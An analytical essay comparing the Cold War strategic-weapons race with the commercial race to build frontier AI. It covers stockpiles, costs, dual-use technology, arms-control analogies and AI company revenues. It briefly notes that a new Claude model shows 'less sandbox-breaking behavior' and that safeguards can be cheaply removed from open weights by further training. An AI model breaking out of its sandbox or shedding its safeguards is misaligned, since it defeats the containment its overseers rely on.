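# Commercial general-purpose AI and dedicated strategic weapons: how the two differ as objects of a race

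## Cold War strategic weapons and frontier AI: the facts needed for the comparison

In a technology race, each side develops a technology faster, or builds more of it, than it would without a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop and build strategic weapons from the 1940s until the end of the Cold War. Strategic weapons are meant to strike an adversary's homeland or nuclear forces, and are chiefly nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. In the 2020s, companies are racing to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, and their governments have a stake in the result.

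Politicians and executives often reason from the Cold War arms race to the AI race. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists some of their proposals. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear power plants. The paper itself argues that AI and nuclear weapons differ more than they resemble each other. If that is right, three questions need separate answers for AI: who funds the race, how fast capability spreads from its first developer to others, and whether states could agree on limits.

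### Warheads, missiles and the people who made them

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms and, in thermonuclear designs, also from fusing light ones. Splitting requires fissile material, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* defines as material consisting mainly of atoms that are very likely to split when they absorb a neutron of any energy. The handbook gives uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as examples. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of this material, called the critical mass.

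Obtaining that quantity is hard. Natural uranium is only about 0.72 percent uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share by passing the uranium through a long series of machines. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that these materials are the limiting factor in building a bomb. Knowledge of how to build one spread early despite secrecy, and countries as poor as North Korea and Pakistan eventually did so, but each first had to get the material.

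The warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. In the narrow sense, a warhead is designed to fit a particular missile or other carrier, whereas a bomb is dropped from an aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons* uses "warhead" for both, as does most writing on the subject. A delivery vehicle carries the warhead to its target and may itself need a platform. For example, a Trident missile is a delivery vehicle, and the submarine that launches it is the platform.

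A ballistic missile fires its engines at the start of its flight and then coasts along an arc. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is land-based and has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The United States classes a warhead as strategic if it travels on an ICBM, a submarine-launched ballistic missile or a heavy bomber. All other nuclear weapons are non-strategic, or "tactical", and in the Cold War these included artillery shells, depth charges and air-defence missiles. In 2020, the American strategic force had 400 ICBMs, 240 missiles on 14 submarines, and 60 nuclear-capable bombers.

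In the United States, the federal government ordered all of these weapons. The production complex began in 1942 with the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that built the first bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*. In 1946 Congress handed the work to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which concentrated production in fewer and much larger sites in the 1950s, according to *A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado*. The government owned the sites and contractors ran them. The commission's successor, an agency of the Department of Energy, still designs, produces and dismantles the warheads, while the Department of Defense is responsible for the delivery systems, according to a declassified manual on The Black Vault, a website of government records. Each year a presidential directive sets how many warheads of each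 type to hold, and Congress authorises the money. The Soviet Union had no private arms industry, so state ministries did the equivalent work.

### How the stockpiles rose and fell

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, a few months after an American intelligence report had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. Both countries then built large arsenals. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. It stood at 22,217 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, at 13,708 in 1992 and at 3,748 in September 2023.

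Soviet figures are estimates, and they disagree. An older series in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* appears to put the Soviet total at 39,197 in 1985, 45,000 in 1986 and 35,000 in 1991. The jump of almost 6,000 in one year, and the use of only round thousands after it, suggest that the series is a rough reconstruction. The Diplomat (2013) gave a lower world total for 1986, almost 64,500. Subtracting the official American count and roughly a thousand British, French and Chinese warheads leaves about 40,000 for the Soviet Union. On either figure, the Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two decades after the American one peaked.

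*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the world peak higher, at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and estimates the total at the start of 2026 at about 12,187. Nine countries hold those warheads, but the United States and Russia have some 86 percent of them. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The totals include tactical weapons, which account for part of the reduction. The United States has cut its stock of them by more than 90 percent since September 1991.

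The United States and the Soviet Union built more warheads than they held at any one time, because they were replacing old designs as well as adding to their stockpiles. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculated that the United States had built more than 66,500 warheads since 1945, over twice its peak stockpile, and that the Soviet Union and Russia had built some 55,000.

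### How companies make and sell a frontier model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To make one, a developer starts with many thousands of specialised chips that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The developer installs them in a data centre, a building with the electricity and cooling they need, and links them so that they can work on one job.

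That job is the training run. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, chunks of roughly a word or less, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further rounds of training use worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a test. The result is a finished set of weights. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

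Engineers measure compute, the computing work chips do, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for the simplest designs is six operations per weight for each token in training and two in inference. Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each token of later use would take 2 × 10¹² FLOP. Customers would have to put 60 trillion tokens through the model before inference had used as much compute as training. The developer pays for training before the first sale, then pays for inference with every sale. Robichaud wrote in 2023 that training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

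Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they control. Customers reach the model through an app or an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the API price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A company that sells access this way can screen each request, change the model or cut a customer off.

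The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run on their own chips. Once the weights are published, the developer permanently loses control of them. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's restrictions by training it a little further. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight flagship releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, and customers can download none of them. However, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model.

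A customer buys the weights plus a set of conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They differ in their model safeguards, the filters and refusals a developer builds around a model. Fable is on general sale. It blocks requests to write code that exploits software flaws and most requests for biology research, which an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos has fewer blocks, and organisations must pass Anthropic's vetting to use it.

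In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. Independent rankings differ on which is best. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 topped one widely cited index, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra's risk as "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and sells it to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

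### Limits on capability and limits on use

States can try to restrain a race through capability limits, which restrict what a party may build or hold, or through use limits, which restrict what it may do with things it is free to own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set a capability limit, under which members that had not already tested nuclear weapons undertook not to acquire them. Klyman and Piliero give several examples of use limits. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by warships but did not limit the ships themselves. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though both countries kept the means to do so.

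For AI, a ceiling on the compute used in a training run would be a capability limit. A promise to restrict the use of AI in influence operations, which Klyman and Piliero recommend, would be a use limit. A government can break a use limit immediately because it still has the means. To break a capability limit, it would first have to build what the limit rules out, which takes time and may be visible, but its rivals need some way to check what it has.

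### Four features side by side

| | Strategic weapon | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys it | The government that ordered it | Individuals, companies and governments |
| How many uses it has | A few, all military | An open-ended number, mostly civilian |
| What another copy costs | New fissile material, a new warhead and usually a new place on a missile or bomber | Almost nothing to duplicate the weights; chips and electricity for each copy that runs |
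| What physical object there is to count | Warheads, missiles, silos, submarines, bombers | Chips and data centres |

Contractors could profit from making warheads, but they could lawfully sell them only to their government. The named users of Fable 5.2, by contrast, include the trading firm Jump Trading and the software company Box. Governments also buy frontier models but seldom build them. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments.

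A single release of a general-purpose AI model can have a wide range of uses. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 write a prototype operating system from an empty folder, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), and Anthropic credits the model with finishing a calculation about black holes that physicists had given up as too laborious. Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test that Anthropic designed and ran. The same skill can be used to repair a program or to break into it. A finished nuclear warhead has no civilian use, although nuclear technology is also used in power stations.

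The two differ most in what it takes to copy them. Every warhead needed its own fissile material, and technicians then had to keep replacing the parts that decay. Disposal was also slow. The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between fiscal years 1994 and 2023 and still had about 2,000 in the queue. The trillion weights of the invented model above would take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one ordinary disk drive, but every running copy also occupies chips. For the operating-system project, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, separate running instances that wrote and tested code around the clock for eight days. Creating them required computing power but no further training of the model.

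Every American warhead has a serial number, but this helps the owner count warheads more than it helps a rival. Kristensen and colleagues stress that most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, and Cold War treaties dealt mainly with missiles and other launchers, which are harder to hide than warheads. Robichaud notes that outsiders can locate and observe the server clusters that train frontier AI models, and Klyman and Piliero put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds in 2024. But the same cluster can train a model, serve customers or do unrelated work. An observer can estimate a country's computing capacity by counting its chips, but cannot tell from that count how capable its best model is or how many copies of the weights exist.

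## Single-use, dual-use and general-purpose: where the contrast holds

A warhead and an AI model differ in how many uses they have, and writers describe this difference with three terms. A dedicated, or single-use, weapon is built for military use and has no civilian market of its own. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose technology is used by most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it.

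These terms can overlap because "dedicated" describes an object, while "dual-use" and "general-purpose" describe a technology. For example, the guidance computer in a nuclear missile is a dedicated object built from electronics, a general-purpose technology. Dual use is also a much weaker condition than general purpose, because a technology with one civilian use and one military use is dual-use even if most industries don't need it.

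### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists still use the criteria that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995. The criteria start with a generic function that many products need. The steam engine and later the electric motor supplied continuous rotary motion, and integrated circuits supplied binary logic.

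A technology that performs such a function is general-purpose if it meets three criteria. It must be pervasive, meaning that a wide range of sectors use it as an input. It must keep improving, so that the function becomes cheaper or better and worth adopting in new sectors. It must also have what the two economists call innovational complementarities: advances in the technology make research in the sectors that use it more productive, and those sectors' inventions make further advances in the technology more profitable.

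The electric motor met all three criteria. Its share of installed horsepower in the United States rose from under 5 percent around 1900 to over 80 percent by 1930, as electricity became cheaper and motors more efficient. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand near it. Small electric motors let factory owners rearrange the whole factory around the flow of work.

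This feedback between a technology and its users matters for a race because each new use that customers find for AI gives developers another reason to improve it, whereas an air force that receives a warhead does not find new markets for it. However, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also showed that the feedback can be weaker than is best for society, because neither the developer nor the user collects the full benefit of its own inventions and each has trouble predicting what the other will invent.

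### Frontier AI against the criteria

Most of the evidence covers AI or generative AI in general, of which frontier models are only the most capable part. Surveys of firms disagree widely on how pervasive AI is. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares a U.S. Census Bureau survey, in which roughly 17 percent of firms used AI as of March 2026, with a McKinsey survey that reported 88 percent in November 2025. It attributes much of the gap to differences in who responded. The Census Bureau takes a representative sample, which contains few large corporations, while McKinsey's respondents are mainly from large ones. Many people who use AI at work also use it only occasionally. Gallup found that half of American workers had tried it at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

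*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. The number of tokens it generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. The researchers also used software to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task. Writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common tasks, but workers also used the product for planning, data analysis, finance and legal work. All five authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and their sample contains only its customers. The study is good evidence that one product can serve many kinds of office work, but not of how far AI has spread among other firms.

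Continuing improvement is easier to establish, but higher test scores are not enough to show it, because developers can raise them by spending more on compute and data. Baily and colleagues therefore ask whether users get more for the same cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The cost of one trillion operations per second on a graphics chip also fell, from about $1,160 in 2007 to about $20 in 2024. These figures compare a $349 chip that performed 0.3 trillion operations per second with a $299 chip that performed 15.1 trillion.

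The evidence for further invention is weaker. The criterion concerns inventions by the sectors that adopt the technology, but AI developers and their main chip supplier made the examples that Baily and colleagues list: ChatGPT's conversational interface, Nvidia's tools for connecting models to robots, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) offers a better example, though it comes from software, the industry closest to AI. It found that generative AI led programmers to experiment with software libraries they had not used before, and to combine libraries in ways that were new worldwide.

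Elsewhere, the necessary reorganisation may take a long time. Baily and colleagues note that earlier kinds of AI spread mostly among firms that were highly digital from the start, which had less to reorganise. They also note that engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the resulting surge in productivity came about fifty years later.

Calvino, Haerle and Liu conclude in the OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, though on early evidence. Applying that label to frontier AI in 2026 is therefore partly a forecast. The contrast with warheads holds regardless of the forecast, because it requires only that AI companies have paying customers in many industries, which they already do.

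### The civilian parts of the nuclear enterprise

A finished nuclear warhead has almost no use other than as a weapon, but the industry that produces it also has civilian uses. Nuclear technology had no civilian use until the 1950s, when the first power reactors began to generate electricity. Since then, civilian and military programmes have used much of the same equipment and knowledge.

Klyman and Piliero argue that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear technology, and that AI has no equivalent. They write that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, and that these two processes have no peaceful purpose. The United States uses this separation in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Its partners receive fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type, and in return agree not to enrich uranium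 or use heavy-water reactors, which can run on natural uranium and are well suited to producing plutonium.

The separation between civilian and military nuclear technology holds for a country that imports its reactor fuel, but is much less clear for one that makes its own. Light-water reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both if the operators reconnect them or pass the uranium through again. Reprocessing, which can supply plutonium for weapons, also has a civilian use. France, for instance, recovers plutonium from spent fuel and mixes it into new fuel for power reactors.

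A short calculation shows how close the civilian and military processes are. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. They assign each kilogram of uranium a value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)],

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. The work required is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the uranium fed in. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium at 0.72 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste. A kilogram of reactor fuel at 4 percent then takes about 5.2 SWU, and a kilogram of bomb material at 90 percent takes about 192. However, the plant could make that kilogram of bomb material from about 24 kilograms of reactor fuel, and producing the fuel would already have taken about 127 SWU. By the time a plant has made ordinary reactor fuel, it has done about two-thirds of the work of making bomb material.

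Power reactors also need far more uranium than bombs do. A large reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. An enrichment plant that could supply one such reactor could instead produce about 545 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its rough figure for one weapon, so the plant's yearly output would be enough for about 20 weapons.

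Reprocessing has peaceful uses, contrary to Klyman and Piliero's claim, but a civilian plant can also serve a military purpose. Civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart by the material than by the plant. Uranium enriched to 4 percent cannot fuel a bomb, and an inspector can measure enrichment from a sample. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, which is one reason civilian plants need nuclear safeguards, the international inspection and accounting of nuclear material.

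### Peaceful nuclear explosions

For a few decades, governments even looked for civilian uses for nuclear explosions. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission announced its Plowshare Program in June 1958. The proposed uses included digging canals and harbours and cutting routes for roads and railways, according to NNSS (2023), the Nevada site where the United States tested nuclear weapons. The programme carried out 27 tests with 35 detonations between December 1961 and May 1973, according to the Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*.

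The results were poor. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* reports that engineers tested only two applications in the field: large excavations, and breaking up rock to release natural gas. In the Gasbuggy gas test, the explosion created an underground chimney about 100 metres high and 50 metres wide. Gas production rose six- to eightfold, but the gas had quality problems, according to *The Plowshare Program*, a history by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Engineers showed that gas stimulation was technically feasible but not that it would be profitable, and they showed neither for large excavations.

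Excavation also faced a legal problem. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, as Physics Today notes, and an explosion that digs a canal throws debris into the air. The American programme ended in the mid-1970s, after industry lost interest and the public grew worried about the environment.

The Soviet programme was larger and lasted longer. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, for about 13 applications. More than half were used either to create cavities in salt for storing gas condensate, a liquid obtained from natural gas, or to send shock waves deep underground to study the Earth's crust. The programme shows that nuclear explosives could have repeated civilian uses. But the state was both the supplier and the customer, so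 these uses never created a civilian market like the one for AI.

Arms control also could not treat these explosions as purely civilian, since a country could learn about weapons from any of them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate treaty on peaceful explosions in 1976, but *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, another Livermore paper, gives the American view that a comprehensive test ban would have to cover them too. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which both the United States and Russia later signed, covers them, as Nordyke notes. The United States lost little by giving up peaceful explosions, because its programme had ended years earlier without producing a viable industry.

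### The military parts of the AI enterprise

AI also has a production chain that can end in a dedicated weapon. Companies install chips in data centres and use them to train a base model, a broadly capable model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. An arms manufacturer or a ministry can then build that model into a military system. Such a system may have no civilian market, for example if it selects targets for a missile.

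| Stage | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic input | Natural uranium: becomes reactor fuel or bomb material | AI chips: run civilian or military software |
| Large facility | Enrichment or reprocessing plant: can serve power stations or a weapons programme | Data centre: can serve civilian or military customers |
| Intermediate product | Enriched uranium: about 4 percent for most power reactors, about 90 percent for weapons | Base model: the same weights can serve both |
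| Finished military product | Warhead: almost entirely military | Targeting system or autonomous weapon: military |

Nuclear and AI facilities are both dual-use, and the contrast between the two technologies is sharpest in the intermediate product. Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and an inspector can distinguish it from weapons material by measuring its enrichment level. No comparable measurement shows whether a base model is civilian or military. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists find new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin, and that a program for writing mass emails could just as easily produce disinformation.

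The conclusion that no "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones is too strong for models that stay on a developer's servers. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, differ only in their safeguards. However, Anthropic can change those safeguards, and anyone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

The AI chain also stays civilian for longer. A uranium enrichment programme becomes recognisably military when it makes bomb-grade material, before anyone has assembled a warhead. An AI developer can complete the most expensive steps, including the training run, for commercial reasons, and military users may then need to add only their own data, software and equipment.

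### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the nuclear analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, use these differences to argue that nuclear non-proliferation is a poor model for governing AI. They give three reasons in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). AI has a much wider scope than nuclear technology. It also has no excludable input, which is something that a capability requires and that its holders can withhold from others. Finally, AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas the bomb's was all-or-nothing.

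They note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and that fission's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI has uses across the economy, and they expect its most common military uses to be tools other than weapons, such as decision-support software. They therefore say that AI "is not itself a weapon". This is true of a base model, but it does not by itself rule out nuclear-style controls. A centrifuge is not a weapon either, but the IAEA inspects enrichment plants because of what they could produce. Governments could in principle monitor the largest training runs in the same way, while leaving most uses of AI alone.

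Horowitz and Kahn's argument depends more on the claim about inputs. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear materials for energy and deny them to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if others cannot get the goods without it. The closest AI equivalent to nuclear materials is compute. They accept that its supply is concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and designs that come mostly from Nvidia. But they argue that this dominance is temporary, that smugglers have already taken chips to China despite export controls, and that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Trained models are also software, which people can copy indefinitely.

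Other researchers think chips are excludable enough to matter. Klyman and Piliero also doubt the nuclear analogy, but they see one fortunate similarity in that both technologies need finite physical inputs. According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sastry and colleagues argue that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms do not, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also accept two limits to the comparison: chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to the release of trained weights.

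Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the contrast when they describe the nuclear inputs as finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Enriching or reprocessing those materials is harder than obtaining them, and is an industrial bottleneck just as chipmaking is. The more important difference is that a warhead uses up its material, whereas a chip can train one model after another. Their premise is strong for models with public weights, which anyone with enough chips can run, but weaker for new frontier models, which take a very large supply of compute to train.

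Horowitz and Kahn's final reason is that the strategic value of AI, like that of the combustion engine or electricity, depends on how well it performs, so a country with slightly weaker models can still gain much of the benefit. By contrast, they argue, a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old and simple bomb has enormous consequences for its relations with others. They add that if open models good enough for most business and military work follow closely behind the best ones, controlling the leading companies and chips will do little to limit the uses that matter.

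The all-or-nothing account of the bomb fits a country acquiring its first weapon much better than it fits a race between two countries that already have them. Both superpowers kept enlarging their stockpiles for decades after their first tests, so neither acted as if its first bomb had provided all the strategic value available.

AI might also turn out to have a threshold. Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, could give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI's value all-or-nothing too. They answer that the concept is ambiguous and unproven, and that advanced AI has strategic value well before that point. That earlier value explains why countries want AI now, but it does not rule out a threshold. If governments came to believe in one, they would have much stronger reasons to race towards it and to stop a rival from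 reaching it first.

Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on bodies that already govern widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and on agreements such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Their case is strongest against a regime that tries to keep AI away from most countries, and it applies less to an agreement between leading rivals. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their missiles, both could already build them, so the limits did not depend on either side withholding an input from the other.

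### What the nuclear analogy is still good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that comparing them can be useful even when researchers do not want to copy a nuclear policy. Her selection may favour that conclusion, because she left out works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, which could exclude some critics of the comparison.

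Hatz suggests that research on deterrence and arms races can supply precise concepts for describing how rivals respond to each other. She cites a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma, in which one side's attempt to protect itself makes the other less secure, with features of patent races. In their model, investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. The concepts also help to show how AI competition differs from an arms race. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is general-purpose, although they accept that an arms race in military applications could form part of it.

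Two works in the review also draw warnings about AI from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They infer that a rival is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that preserves another country's lead. Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and concludes that a leading AI developer cannot count on a long period without competition in which to work on safety.

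The last use of the analogy is to widen the range of policies people will consider. Between 1944 and 1951, officials and scientists seriously discussed placing nuclear technology under international control, an idea that would have seemed naive in ordinary times. Some researchers now use that history to argue for similarly ambitious controls on AI. Hatz regards this as a benefit of the analogy, but Horowitz and Kahn see it as the greatest drawback. They think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes governments' time away from more practical rules.

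## Who pays for the race

Governments paid for the nuclear arms race out of taxes and borrowing, whereas companies pay for most of the AI race with money from customers, investors and lenders. A legislature that wants to slow its country's weapons programme can cut its funding, but no single body decides how much the world spends on frontier AI.

### What nuclear weapons cost

An American weapons programme depends on annual appropriations. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress passes laws that let each agency spend up to a set amount. Money spent on a new missile cannot go to tanks, hospitals or tax cuts. The finished missile earns nothing, and the government must keep paying for crews and spare parts for as long as it keeps the weapon.

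The Manhattan Project accounts for less than half of 1 percent of the cost of American nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. It cost $20 billion up to August 1945, according to Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2008). That figure comes from *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study edited by Stephen Schwartz that tried to count every cost of the weapons. Schwartz's summary, Brookings' *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, gives a total of nearly $5.5 trillion for 1940 to 1996. Both figures are adjusted for inflation to 1996 dollars.

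The total covers much more than warheads. Physics Today lists $937 billion for defences against nuclear attack and $831 billion for targeting and controlling the weapons. It also notes that the whole programme cost more than Medicare and veterans' benefits combined over the same years. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, puts nuclear weapons at roughly 29 percent of American military spending in the period.

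These figures are estimates. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, calls $5.5 trillion a minimum because data for some programmes are missing and the costs of others are hard to separate. The Department of Defense disputed the figure of $35.1 billion for fiscal year 1998 on the day the study came out, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Study Challenges US Nuclear Costs* (1998).

The latest ten-year projection, the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), puts the cost of current plans at $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year. This is 25 percent more than the office's previous projection. The total is based on budget plans and includes expected inflation. It comprises $357 billion for operating and sustaining the forces, $309 billion for new delivery systems and weapons, $72 billion for the laboratories and factories, $79 billion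 for communications and early warning, and a $129 billion allowance for programmes that go over budget.

The *Atomic Audit* total averages about $96 billion a year, almost the same as CBO's. However, American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the planned spending is only about half the earlier average in real terms. Part of that gap arises because CBO leaves out missile defence and the clean-up of old sites, which *Atomic Audit* includes.

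### How the commercial loop works

Investors pay for the compute and staff behind an AI developer's first model. Any revenue left after the cost of inference goes towards training the next one. If that model is better, customers buy more, and the growth attracts more investors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, shows how fast this loop can turn. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or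 about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue.

Better models may lead to higher earnings, but the effect is hard to isolate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports the slowdown. Anthropic's revenue grew about 145 percent from the first quarter to the second, then 47 percent from the second to the third. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew around 50 percent, to $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If customers switch to whichever model is better, a company can improve its model and still lose sales to a rival that improved more.

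Companies often describe their size by a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above the revenue it has booked. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for that year, and passed $19 billion by early March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank in its first filing, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). That would raise its run rate to $52 billion.

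### How much customers pay

An operating loss is the amount by which a business's operating costs exceed its revenue. Adding the loss to the revenue gives the operating costs, and dividing the revenue by those costs gives the share that customers covered.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04bn | $0.55bn | 7% | Annual accounts |
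| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.98bn | 11% | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn | 36% | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24bn | $1.26bn | 96% | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10bn | $13.5bn | 43% | Press reports |

Auditors have to check the annual accounts in an American share-sale filing but not the quarterly results, and Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from journalists who cite investor presentations or people familiar with its finances. The figures vary with what the journalists count. PYMNTS cites an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*,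 cites $13.5 billion including staff pay in shares. The table uses the larger figure because Anthropic's operating loss also includes such pay.

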